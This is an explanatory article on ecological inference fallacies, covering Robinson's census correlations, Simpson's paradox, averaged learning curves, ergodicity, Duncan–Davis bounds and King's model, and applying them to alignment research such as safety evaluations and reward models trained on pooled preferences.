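# Ecological inference errors in alignment research

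## What is an ecological inference, and how does it go wrong?

An ecological inference is a conclusion about individuals that rests on statistics about the groups they belong to. Sociologists used the word "ecological" for studies whose data describe areas, such as census tracts or states. For example, a researcher might know every county's smoking rate and lung cancer rate, but not which people smoked and which fell ill. If she concludes from these rates that smokers get lung cancer more often, she is making an ecological inference. Her conclusion is true, but the county figures alone do not establish it, and the same reasoning applied to other data can give an answer with the wrong sign.

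Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of its evidence consists of pooled statistics, such as means, rates, correlations and fitted curves, which researchers compute over many units at once. A unit is whatever the claim is about, such as a person, a prompt (the input a user gives a model), a task, a training run, a whole model or a mechanism inside one. A pooled statistic would describe each unit well enough if the units differed only by random noise. It may not when there is heterogeneity, meaning real differences between units rather than noise within one.

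### Robinson's census study

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 United States census to calculate the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy, first across states and then across individuals. The correlation between the share of a state's residents who were born abroad and the share who were illiterate was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals, the correlation was +0.118. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the country. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born were unusually literate.

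Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. They corrected the correlation across states to −0.46, which does not change his argument.

Robinson also correlated race with illiteracy. This time the correlations had the same sign but different sizes. They were 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across the nine divisions into which the Census Bureau grouped the states. All three calculations used the same people with the same attributes, and differed only in how the people were grouped.

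His explanation is that a percentage for an area depends only on totals, while an individual correlation also depends on how many people belong to both groups. In New England, the census counted 6.7 million people aged ten or over, of whom 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. 4,000 people were both, but the two percentages would have been the same if that number had been zero or 76,000. Statisticians call a quantity "identified" if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. Area percentages put bounds on an individual correlation but do not identify it. Assuming that the areas are alike in the right respect can narrow it further.

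Robinson never used the name "ecological fallacy". The statistician Andrew Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the name to a 1958 article by Hanan Selvin. They also point out that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had described the same error in 1939, eleven years before Robinson, under a title that called it a fallacy to impute correlations found for groups to individuals.

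The label now covers several mistakes, three of which matter for alignment research: assuming that a group's mean describes each member, that a relation between groups also holds within them, and that a curve averaged over units describes an individual unit. They need separate treatment because they require different evidence.

### Reading a mean as a fact about each member

The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Appendix F* gives the example of inferring that Sally likes Star Wars from the fact that most people do. Hardly anyone would make the mistake in that form, but it is easier to make with an average, because an average looks like a measurement.

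Developers use preference data to teach language models what a good answer is. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and use its scores to train the language model. Suppose that 100 annotators could report exactly how much they prefer one answer to another. Sixty prefer a blunt answer by 1 point, and forty prefer a gentle answer by 4 points. The mean preference is 1 point in favour of the gentle answer, although most annotators prefer the blunt one and none prefers the gentle one by 1 point.

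According to *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, Craig Speelman and Marek McGann trace this habit in psychology to a tacit assumption that averaging removes noise and gives a clearer view of some true value. That assumption works for measuring one table ten times, but ten different people may not share a single true value.

A hypothesis about an effect can also be right about a group and wrong about the vast majority of the people in it, as *The mean as a multilevel issue* points out in a comment on Speelman and McGann's work. The same arithmetic applies to a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input. Researchers often average the activations over one set of inputs, subtract the average over another set, and treat the difference as a direction that stands for some trait, such as honesty. Suppose adding this direction to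 the activations raises an honesty score by 0.5 on average. The score may have risen by 0.5 on every input, or it may have risen by 14 on a tenth of the inputs and fallen by 1 on the rest.

### Reading a relation between groups as a relation within them

Robinson's immigrants are a case of this error, and the general mechanism fits in one equation. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means; it is positive when the two tend to be high together, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If every unit belongs to one group *G*, then

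cov(*X*, *Y*) = E[cov(*X*, *Y* | *G*)] + cov(E[*X* | *G*], E[*Y* | *G*])

Total covariance equals the mean covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group means, with each group weighted by its size. To prove this, we split each unit's deviation from the overall mean into its deviation from its group's mean and the group mean's deviation from the overall mean, then multiply out. The cross terms vanish because deviations from a group's mean average to zero within that group.

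*Socioeconomic deprivation and health and the ecological fallacy*, a commentary for epidemiologists, gives a small example. In one area, 100 of 1,000 people are exposed to a hazard and 100 of the 1,000 are ill. In another, both figures are 300 of 1,000. The area with more exposure has more illness, but within each area exposed and unexposed people are equally likely to be ill (10% in the first, 30% in the second). If exposure and illness are coded as 0 or 1, the total covariance is 0.01. The within-area term is zero, so all of the covariance comes from the difference between the area means. The commentary also notes that studies of individuals do support the link between deprivation and poor health, so an ecological inference can be invalid and still have a true conclusion.

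The two terms can also have opposite signs. For example, a chatbot might answer two casual questions and two hard math questions, with length measured in hundreds of words and users rating each answer out of ten. The casual answers have lengths 1 and 3 and ratings 7 and 9, respectively. The math answers have lengths 7 and 9 and ratings 1 and 3. Within each group the longer answer gets the higher rating, and the within-group covariance is +1. The group means for length and rating are (2, 8) and (8, 2), and their covariance is −9. The total covariance is −8, so anyone who plotted all four answers together would conclude that users dislike length.

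The two terms can vary independently because the within-group term uses only distances from each group's own mean. Adding 6 to every rating of a mathematical answer leaves that term at +1 but raises the covariance of the means from −9 to zero. In practice, the two terms often have different causes as well. The reasons that answers to mathematical questions are long and get low ratings may differ from the reasons a user prefers one answer to another.

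Dividing the identity through by the standard deviations gives Robinson's own formula, here rearranged:

*r* = η<sub>X</sub>η<sub>Y</sub> *r*<sub>e</sub> + √(1 − η<sub>X</sub>²) √(1 − η<sub>Y</sub>²) *r*<sub>w</sub>

Here *r* is the correlation across all individuals, *r*<sub>e</sub> is the correlation of the group means, and *r*<sub>w</sub> is the correlation within groups. Each η² is the share of a variable's variance that lies between groups. For foreign birth and illiteracy across the nine census divisions, *r* is 0.118 and *r*<sub>e</sub> is −0.619. The first term on the right is therefore negative, so the within-division correlation must be larger than 0.118. Compared with others in their division, immigrants were at a greater disadvantage than the national figure suggests. The formula also explains the rise from 0.773 to 0.946 in the figures on race. Merging small areas into large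 ones leaves less of the variance between areas, so both η values fall and *r*<sub>e</sub> must rise for the equation to hold. The correlation within areas also rises, which on its own would lower *r*<sub>e</sub>, but Robinson found that this effect was much weaker.

The same thing happens in regression. Lancaster University's *Ecological bias* uses a model in which an individual's outcome changes by β for each unit of their own exposure, and by a further γ for each unit of their group's average exposure. A line through the group means then has a slope of β + γ. In the chatbot example, the slope within each kind of question is +1 and the slope through the two means is −1, so γ is −2. Someone who has only the group means sees −1 and can't separate β from γ, however many more group means they collect.

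Émile Durkheim's work on suicide, the subject of Selvin's article, shows what γ can hide. Prussian provinces with more Protestants had higher suicide rates. According to Lancaster University's account, suicide among non-Protestants was most frequent in the provinces with the most Protestants, and this appears to explain the pattern across provinces. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that Protestants were more likely to take their own lives, although that is the obvious reading.

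A group can be a single person, and the units can be that person's test sittings, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Each person does slightly worse on an IQ test after drinking more coffee. But people with more education drink more coffee and also score higher, so coffee seems to help a great deal when all the sittings are pooled. The encyclopedia adapted the example from *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013), which argues that reversals are most likely when a researcher moves between levels, from a population to its subgroups or from subgroups to individuals.

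The sociologists Robinson discussed used area data because they had no other data. Alignment researchers usually have a record of every annotator's choice or every model response and pool the records themselves, so they often could have computed the within-group term but did not.

### Reading an averaged curve as the curve of a unit

A scaling curve plots a model's error or success against the resources used to make it, such as computing power, training data or parameters. Researchers use these curves to forecast what larger models will do. The points are often averages over many test items or tasks, and the curves are often smooth.

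Psychologists' standard way to show learning was to average all subjects' performance in the first block of trials, then in the second, and so on. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* repeats a warning by the psychologist Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves produce the same mean curve, so the mean curve generally does not determine the form of the individual curves. The paper focuses on people who learn to sort objects by a rule. A person may discover the rule in an instant, going from guesswork to near-perfect answers, but different people discover it at different times. The average for each block then mixes people who have found the rule with people who have not, so it rises gradually even though nobody learned gradually.

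In the extreme case, each unit fails every trial before its own moment *t*<sub>i</sub> and passes every trial after it. The average at time *t* is then the share of units with *t*<sub>i</sub> below *t*, so the curve accurately shows how the moments of discovery are spread over the group. It contains no information about how fast any unit learns.

*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports a similar result. Most bees began responding to the trained signal early and kept responding, while some never responded. The group's learning curve peaked around when the last responders started. The height of the peak was, to within about 1%, the share of bees that ever responded multiplied by how consistently they responded. A peak of 60% could therefore come from a group in which every bee responds six times in ten, or from one in which a third never respond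 and the rest respond nine times in ten.

Averaging can also change the mathematical family of a curve. Suppose each person forgets exponentially, remembering a fraction e<sup>−λt</sup> after time *t*, but the rate λ differs between people. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the group average is 1/(1 + *mt*). This is a power function, which eventually falls much more slowly than an exponential because the slowest forgetters account for most of what is still remembered.

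The same drift towards a power function appears in experimental data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, a study of the sense of balance, cites an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 experiments on learning skills. An exponential fitted better than a power function in more than 80% of the individual cases, and averaging biased the result towards a power function. In the balance study, the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when the researchers fitted each person separately, but the difference was negligible when they fitted one curve to all 921 data points. A power law in pooled data is therefore weak evidence of a power law in any single unit. This matters for AI because scaling curves are often power laws.

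### Simpson's paradox in a safety evaluation

In a safety evaluation, researchers give a model a set of prompts and count how often it does something it should not, such as helping with a crime. Some of the prompts are benign, the ordinary requests of ordinary users. Others are adversarial, meaning that someone wrote them to provoke a failure. Here are invented results for two models:

| | Benign prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
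|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 of 100 (1%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 181 of 1,000 (18.1%) |
| Model B | 18 of 900 (2%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) |

Model A fails less often than Model B on benign prompts and also on adversarial ones, but when the results are pooled, it fails more than four times as often as B. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled.

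Each pooled rate is an average of the two rates beside it, weighted by the share of each kind of prompt. For A that is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1%, and for B it is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25% = 4.3%. Comparing the totals therefore mostly compares a hard test with an easy one. If both models get the same mix, with a share *w* of adversarial prompts, A fails on 1 + 19*w* per cent of them and B on 2 + 23*w* per cent, so A does better whatever *w* is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general result that no reversal can occur when the mix is the same on both sides. A reversal is also impossible when the ranges do not overlap. If A's worst rate were below B's best, A would have the lower pooled rate whatever mix of prompts each model was given.

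The covariance identity gives the same answer. Let *X* be 1 for responses from model B and 0 for those from A, let *Y* be 1 for a failure, and let the groups be the two kinds of prompt. The within-group term is positive (+0.0027) because B fails more often on each kind of prompt. The covariance of the group means is negative (−0.0372) because B received most of the easy prompts. They sum to −0.0345, so the total is negative because of how the test assigned prompts to the models.

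The best-known real case concerns graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) reprints figures for six departments, which together admitted 44.5% of the men who applied and 30.4% of the women. In four of the six, women had the higher admission rate. The two departments that admitted more than 60% of their applicants received applications from about half of the men and 7% of the women. The mechanism is the same as in Simpson's paradox, although this is not strictly an example of it because men had the higher admission rate in the other two departments.

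Simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, put the probability of a full reversal at no more than about 3% for tables of counts drawn at random. That figure may not hold for evaluations, because evaluators choose the prompts, and a team that worries about its model may well write more attacks for it. Pooling can also shrink or inflate a difference considerably without reversing it. Splitting the data does not always solve the problem, since which comparison to trust depends on what caused the units to fall into their groups.

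### Why more data or a better-matched test does not help

A larger sample reduces sampling error, which is the gap between a sample and the population it came from, but it does not reduce ecological error. Robinson's figures came from a complete census of 97 million people aged ten or over, so sampling error was negligible, but the individual-level and group-level correlations still had opposite signs.

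The two problems can occur together, and the invented evaluation has both. One failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate above 5%, and 25 in 100 with anything from about 17% to 35%. These counts are too small to be confident that A is the better model on either kind of prompt, but the misleading pooled gap of 13.8 percentage points is about ten standard errors wide and would easily pass a significance test. If every count in the table were 100 times larger, the subgroup differences would be secure too, and the reversal would remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small sample can also show a reversal by chance when the population has none, which is a reason to check the size of the subgroups before explaining a reversal.

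Distribution shift is a separate problem that arises when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in the test, so the test results no longer apply. Part of its effect comes from changing the weights in the same average. If adversarial prompts make up 10% of real traffic instead of 90%, model A's pooled failure rate drops from 18.1% to 2.9% with no change in how it responds to either kind of prompt. But an ecological error can occur without any shift. The 18.1% figure is correct for the 1,000 prompts in A's test as a whole, but it is about 18 times too high as an estimate for a benign prompt from that test.

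## When does a pooled statistic support a claim about an individual?

Model A's pooled failure rate of 18.1% is a bad estimate of its chance of failing on a benign prompt, but it is the correct failure rate for those 1,000 responses as a group. A pooled statistic is sound evidence about the group it describes. It can also support a claim about an individual if the individuals are similar enough, or if the totals allow only small differences between them.

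### When the claim is about the group

Suppose a developer must choose one of two versions of a model for all its users. If the test prompts resemble real traffic, the expected number of failures is the average failure rate times the number of requests, however the failures are spread over users. The developer can therefore choose the version with fewer expected failures without knowing anything about an individual. *Population statistics cannot be used for reliable individual prediction* (Kennaway, 1998) compares people who decide in this way to a casino, which is indifferent to the outcome of any particular bet.

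A randomised trial is also evidence about a group. Each patient would have one outcome with the drug and one without it, but researchers can observe only one of them. The trial can still estimate the average effect, because the mean of the differences equals the difference between the means. But it does not show how many patients the drug helps. If 50% of patients recover without the drug and 60% with it, the drug may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. The trial is enough to decide whether to give the drug to everyone or to no one, but a doctor who can treat patients differently needs to know more.

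Researchers who work on language models are often better placed than the doctor. They can run the same prompt with and without a change to the model, so they can measure both the mean effect and how the effects vary.

### How many units go against the average

Suppose a change to a model raises its honesty score by *m* on average, and the effects on individual prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The change then lowers the score on a share Φ(−*m*/*s*) of prompts, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. This share is 31% if *m* is half of *s* and 16% if *m* equals *s*. It drops below 5% only when *m* is more than 1.64 times *s*. Researchers who add steering vectors to a model's activations call inputs "anti-steerable" if the vector shifts the model's behavior on them in the opposite direction to the one intended.

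Testing more prompts does not reduce the 31%. With 10,000 prompts and *m* = 0.5*s*, the standard error of the mean is *s*/100, so the mean is 50 standard errors above zero. The change still backfires on almost a third of the prompts. A reader who has only the mean and its standard error can calculate *s* by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of prompts.

However, that gives the spread of the measured effects, part of which is noise. Suppose the real effects have a standard deviation equal to their mean, and the noise in each measurement has three times their variance. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of twice the mean, so 31% of them are negative, although the true effect is negative on only 16% of prompts. Separating the real variation from the noise requires repeated measurements of the same unit, which multilevel models can use to estimate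 *s*.

The formula also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the earlier example of an honesty direction, the score rose by 14 on a tenth of the inputs and fell by 1 on the rest. There *m* is 0.5 and *s* is 4.5, so the formula gives 46% as the share of negative effects, but the actual share is 90%. Without any assumption about shape, Cantelli's inequality shows only that the share of units with a zero or negative effect is at most *s*²/(*s*² + *m*²), which is 80% when *m* = 0.5*s*.

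### Predicting a unit from a correlation

Suppose that a score on a cheap test correlates with some behaviour that is expensive to measure. If one unit has an above-average score, how likely is it to be above average on the behaviour too? Kennaway worked this out for two normal variables with correlation ρ. The chance that both fall on the same side of their means is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

To see why, rescale both variables to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write *Y* = ρ*X* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*, where *Z* is a standard normal variable independent of *X*. If we plot each unit at the point (*X*, *Z*), the cloud is round, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. *X* changes sign across one line through the centre, *Y* changes sign across another, and the angle between these lines is arccos(ρ). The signs differ only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up arccos(ρ)/π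 of the circle. The signs therefore agree for a share 1 − arccos(ρ)/π of units, which equals the expression above.

The middle column of this table gives the result for several correlations. The last column gives the share of units whose *X* is extreme enough to make the sign of *Y* at least 95% certain.

| Correlation | Chance of matching signs | Units with a 95% certain sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.4% |
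| 0.8 | 80% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 59% |
| 0.99 | 95.5% | 82% |

Predicting the sign of one variable from another correctly 95% of the time requires a correlation of 0.988, and 99% requires 0.9995. Ranking two randomly chosen units correctly at those rates requires the same correlations. Kennaway cites a survey of sociology papers in which only two of 281 correlations exceeded 0.6.

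This is a demanding standard, and Kennaway grants that beating chance on average is enough for some purposes. Sign errors also fall mostly on units near the mean, where they may not matter much. At a correlation of 0.9, a test can still reliably screen a large minority of units, leaving the rest for direct measurement. But a correlation of 0.5, which would count as substantial in many fields, allows a confident prediction for only about one unit in 250.

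### Variation across people and variation over time

All of this concerns predicting *Y* for someone whose *X* we have observed. Predicting what would happen to *Y* if that person's *X* changed depends instead on the relation within the person, which can have the opposite sign to the relation across people, as in the example of coffee and IQ scores.

A pooled statistic supports a claim about an individual if the process is ergodic, which means that variation across people at one time has the same statistics as variation within one person over time. The idea comes from thermodynamics, and Peter Molenaar brought it to psychology in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) gives two conditions that a normally distributed process must meet to be ergodic. It must be stationary, so that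 a person's mean does not drift and the dependence between two measurements is determined only by the time between them. It must also be homogeneous, so that the same model with the same parameters describes every person. Molenaar argues that learning and development almost always violate stationarity because they consist of change. Training a language model also consists of change, so it almost always violates stationarity too.

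Homogeneity can fail even when everyone responds in the same way, as Hamaker and Schuurman point out in *Ergodicity in psychology* (2025). If coffee lowered every person's score by the same amount, the process would still not be homogeneous, because people differ in their usual coffee intake and usual score.

*Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus, 2018) tests how far real data depart from ergodicity, using six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In each, researchers had measured each person's moods, symptoms or heart activity dozens or hundreds of times. In one dataset, 78 people, most of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, answered surveys on their phones four times a day for 30 days, giving about 130 sets of answers each.

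Fisher and colleagues used these answers to compute each person's correlation between two symptoms over time, which gave 78 correlations. They then built 78 cross-sections, each with one randomly drawn set of answers from every person, and computed the correlation across people in each. If the process were ergodic, the two collections of correlations would have about the same mean and, because the samples were similar in size, a roughly similar spread.

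For depressed mood and worry, the correlation across people averaged 0.71, with a standard deviation of 0.08 between cross-sections. Within people it averaged 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.22 and a range of −0.11 to 0.89. The researchers made nine such comparisons over the six datasets. The two averages roughly agreed in four and disagreed in five. In all nine, the within-person correlations varied more than the cross-sectional ones, with a standard deviation 2.1 to 4 times as large. The ratio averaged 2.84, and it was still 2.56 after the researchers removed the dependence between successive answers.

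These ratios are good evidence against ergodicity. The smaller standard deviation describes how much a group correlation varies between occasions, with the same people in the group each time, so the ratios do not compare the spread of one set of people with the spread of another. Fisher and colleagues also report that the scores themselves had standard deviations 7.85 times larger within individuals. That ratio is less informative because its group figure seems to be the spread of cross-section means, and averaging over dozens of people makes that spread small whether or not the people are alike.

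It is more useful to estimate how many people go against the average. With 130 independent sets of answers per person, sampling error would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.07 between people's correlations, so most of the 0.22 reflects real differences. Removing the noise leaves a standard deviation of about 0.21. If the correlations are roughly normal, the formula for opposite signs then implies that mood and worry are negatively related in about 3% of people. The claim that they rise and fall together therefore holds for nearly everyone in this sample, although 0.71 is a poor estimate of most people's correlation. Fear and avoidance, with a mean correlation of 0.23 and a similar spread, are negatively related in about 14% of people.

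The two averages can agree and still describe many individuals badly. In another dataset, of people with personality disorders, the correlation between positive and negative mood averaged 0.01 across people and 0.05 within them, and "no relation" described the group accurately. But the individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.23, so by the same calculation about 40% of people had a negative one.

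Fisher and colleagues wrote that group findings apply to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Adolf and Fried reply in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* that this condition is stricter than necessary, because group and individual findings can match once researchers control for how people differ. In the coffee example, subtracting each person's averages from their coffee intake and test scores is enough to recover the effect everyone shares. Adolf and Fried add that random assignment lets researchers read a treatment effect as an effect within the average person, as long as the effect is stable over time.

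*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) argues that group data can also rule out some theories about what happens inside individuals, because such theories usually predict patterns across people as well. For example, scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing people with one another, without following a smoker's body through time or running experiments. Ruling out a theory is a weaker inference than taking an individual's numbers directly from the group's, but it doesn't require ergodicity.

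### What totals can establish on their own

All the calculations so far require some data on individuals, but a reader of a published evaluation may have only totals. For example, a developer might report that 5% of all test prompts led to failures and that 20% of the prompts were agentic, meaning they asked the model to carry out a multi-step task with tools. The reader wants the failure rate on agentic prompts.

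Let *x* be the agentic share, *t* the overall failure rate, *b* the failure rate on agentic prompts and *w* the rate on the others. Then

*t* = *xb* + (1 − *x*)*w*

This is one equation with two unknowns, but both unknowns are rates and must lie between 0 and 1. The agentic rate *b* is lowest when as many failures as possible come from the other prompts, and highest when as few as possible do. It must therefore lie between

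max(0, (*t* − (1 − *x*))/*x*) and min(1, *t*/*x*)

These are the Duncan–Davis bounds, which the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published in 1953. In the example, they put the agentic failure rate between 0 and 25%. The other prompts never fail if the agentic rate is 25% and fail 6.25% of the time if it is 0, so the totals don't determine which kind of prompt is riskier.

The bounds are still useful because they hold without any assumption about the model or the prompts. If the requirement is an agentic failure rate below 30%, they are enough to show that it is met. The bounds are also tighter for larger subgroups. If 90% of the prompts were agentic, the upper bound would be 5.6%.

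A weak assumption can narrow the bounds further. If we assume that agentic prompts fail at least as often as the others, *b* is at least the overall rate, and the range shrinks to 5–25%. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) develops this approach, deriving bounds from assumptions about the sign of an association but not its size.

### Goodman's regression

With several groups instead of one, researchers can go beyond bounds and estimate a rate for each type of prompt. Suppose one test suite is 10% agentic and has a 3% failure rate, and another is 30% agentic and has a 7% failure rate. A line through these two points reaches 1% at an agentic share of zero and 21% at a share of 100%. Goodman's regression, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, takes 21% as the failure rate on agentic prompts and 1% as the rate on the rest, though the pooled data alone don't establish this.

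Goodman's regression works if each kind of prompt has the same failure rate in every suite, or at least if any variation in those rates is unrelated to the suite's share of agentic prompts. This is the constancy assumption, which Goodman warned against taking for granted. In the previous section's regression model, where the slope through the group means is β + γ, this assumption means that γ is zero.

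The same totals could also arise if the team that wrote the second suite wrote harder prompts, so that every kind of prompt fails 3% of the time in the first suite and 7% in the second. Agentic prompts would then be no riskier than others in either suite. Since both explanations fit the totals, we can't use the totals to choose between them.

*The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots the 1968 presidential vote for George Wallace, a segregationist, against the Black share of each county's population. In South Carolina, Wallace did worse in counties with more Black residents. In North Carolina he did better in such counties, and a regression on the county data would suggest that Black voters there were more likely than others to support him. In a survey at the time, 0.3% of Black respondents in the former Confederate states who said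 they had voted reported voting for Wallace. White support for him in North Carolina was higher in counties with more Black residents, which violates constancy.

### King's model and its critics

The political scientist Gary King's 1997 book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* combined the Duncan–Davis bounds with Goodman's regression. The Duncan–Davis argument restricts the two unknown rates in each precinct to a line segment. King assumed that the pairs of rates in all precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate falls outside 0 to 1. He estimated this distribution from all the precincts and used it to find a likely point on each segment. Unlike Goodman's regression, this method never produces an impossible rate, and it gives an estimate for each precinct.

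King's basic model still relies on the constancy assumption, because it treats the distribution as the same whatever a precinct's composition. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it needs the same condition as Goodman's regression, plus an assumption about the distribution's shape.

An invented election in a critique of the model, Cho, in *If the Assumption Fits*, makes the problem concrete. Six precincts have 200 voters each. In the three that lean Democratic, 70% of minority voters and 60% of majority voters choose Clinton. In the three that lean Republican, 50% and 30% do. The Democratic precincts also tend to have more minority voters. These are the results over all six:

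| | Minority support | Majority support |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62% | 43% |
| Goodman's regression | 90% | 20% |
| King's basic model | 77% | 30% |

King's model does better than Goodman's regression, but it still estimates a 47-point gap between the groups when the true gap is 19 points. The Duncan–Davis bounds, added up over the precincts, place minority support between 20% and 95%. This range contains the true value but doesn't reveal the error in either estimate. Ansolabehere and Rivers show in *Bias in Ecological Regression* that the regression tends to exaggerate differences in this way when a group votes more cohesively where it is more concentrated.

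In Cho's example, adding each precinct's partisan leaning to the model solves the problem, because the rates are constant among precincts that lean the same way. But an analyst with only totals has to guess which variable to add. Cho illustrated this by grouping 1,646 Californians from a survey into 30 artificial precincts, so the true rates were known. About 53% of Black respondents and 51% of white respondents were college graduates. King's basic model gave estimates of 34% and 57%. Adding income changed them to 51% and 54%, while adding age instead changed them to 17% and 62%. Both variables are plausible choices because both are related to education. The bad estimates for Black respondents had large standard errors, so an analyst could tell they were uncertain, but King's recommended diagnostic plots did not show that the basic model was wrong or that income was the better choice.

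*Ignoramus Ignorabimus* (2008) makes the general criticism that testing the assumptions requires the very data whose absence made them necessary. But totals can sometimes provide evidence against the constancy assumption. If an estimate from many groups falls outside the Duncan–Davis bounds, the assumption is probably false, but an estimate inside the bounds does not confirm it, as the invented election shows.

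Some later methods make weaker assumptions but give a range instead of a single answer. Jiang, King and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, allowed each group's rate to vary linearly with the group's share and used the Duncan–Davis bounds to limit the slope. They tested the method on data with known true values from a collection of 459 datasets. Where the data met their criteria, the ranges were about 45% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds on average and contained the true value more than 97% of the time.

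Kuriwaki and McCartan favour adding variables that make constancy believable, but they acknowledge that this can leave little variation to estimate from. Among southern counties with a similar history of slavery, for example, white support for Wallace may well have been unrelated to the Black share of the population, but that history predicts the Black share so closely that little variation in it remains. When they tested old and new methods on elections with known answers, all the methods tended to exaggerate racial polarisation. Their companion paper, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025), strongly recommends a routine sensitivity analysis, which shows how far an estimate would move if constancy failed by a given amount.

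AI evaluations usually allow an easier remedy. The developer already knows which prompts were agentic and which responses failed, so it can publish separate failure rates for agentic and non-agentic prompts.

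## What does a reward model trained on pooled preferences represent?

A developer who trains a reward model usually pools the choices of many annotators and fits a single set of scores to them. For each pair of answers, the pooled data show only what share of annotators preferred one to the other, much as a precinct's returns show only vote shares. These shares are generally not enough to determine how much people like each answer on average. If the fitted scores are read as average liking, they can put two answers in the wrong order, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

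### How many people's choices become one score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. It assumes that a person has a utility *u* for each answer and chooses A over B with probability

σ(β(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which equals 1/2 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive *x*. The number β measures how reliably choices follow utility. People choose almost at random if β is near zero, and almost always pick the answer they like better if β is very large.

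A reward model gives each answer a score *r*, which implies that an annotator prefers A to B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ is the logistic function. This formula describes one person, but developers fit it to everyone's choices together, and the model receives no information about who made each choice. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If there are only two answers and 53% of annotators prefer A, the best fit is a score difference of 0.12, because σ(0.12) is 0.53. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everybody's choices.

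### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With more than two answers, a single set of scores usually cannot match every pair's win rate. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero shows what the best fit does match. For every answer A,

average over C of σ(*r*(A) − *r*(C)) = average over C of *p*(A, C)

where C is an opponent drawn at random and *p*(A, C) is the share of annotators who prefer A to C. The right-hand side is A's Borda count, the chance that it wins against a random opponent. (Jean-Charles de Borda promoted an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.) The left-hand side rises with *r*(A) and is the same function for every answer, so the answer with the higher Borda count always gets the higher score.

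Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and lets each answer take any score. A real reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this restriction can make the model score B above A even when every annotator prefers A. They also note that many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. The scores then rank answers by how many pairwise majorities they win, regardless of the size of each majority.

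Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the Borda result for data with hidden context, meaning any information that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to help high-school students apply to college, and asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The majority gains slightly, while low-income students lose information they need to plan how to pay for college. As with the blunt and gentle answers, the option that most people mildly prefer wins, although the other is better on average.

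Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals its average percentile rank, which is the share of answers it beats for each user, averaged over users. A percentile cannot go above 100% however strongly someone feels, so strong feelings count for less than they would in an average of utilities. That may be an advantage, since a system that maximised average utility could serve whoever has the most extreme preferences. Borda count and average utility rank answers in the same order if users' deviations from the average utility are independent between answers and follow the same distribution for each answer. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because users differ far more about the grant than about most other content.

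Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which the scores favour an answer that nobody likes much. Three equally common types of user have these utilities for summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
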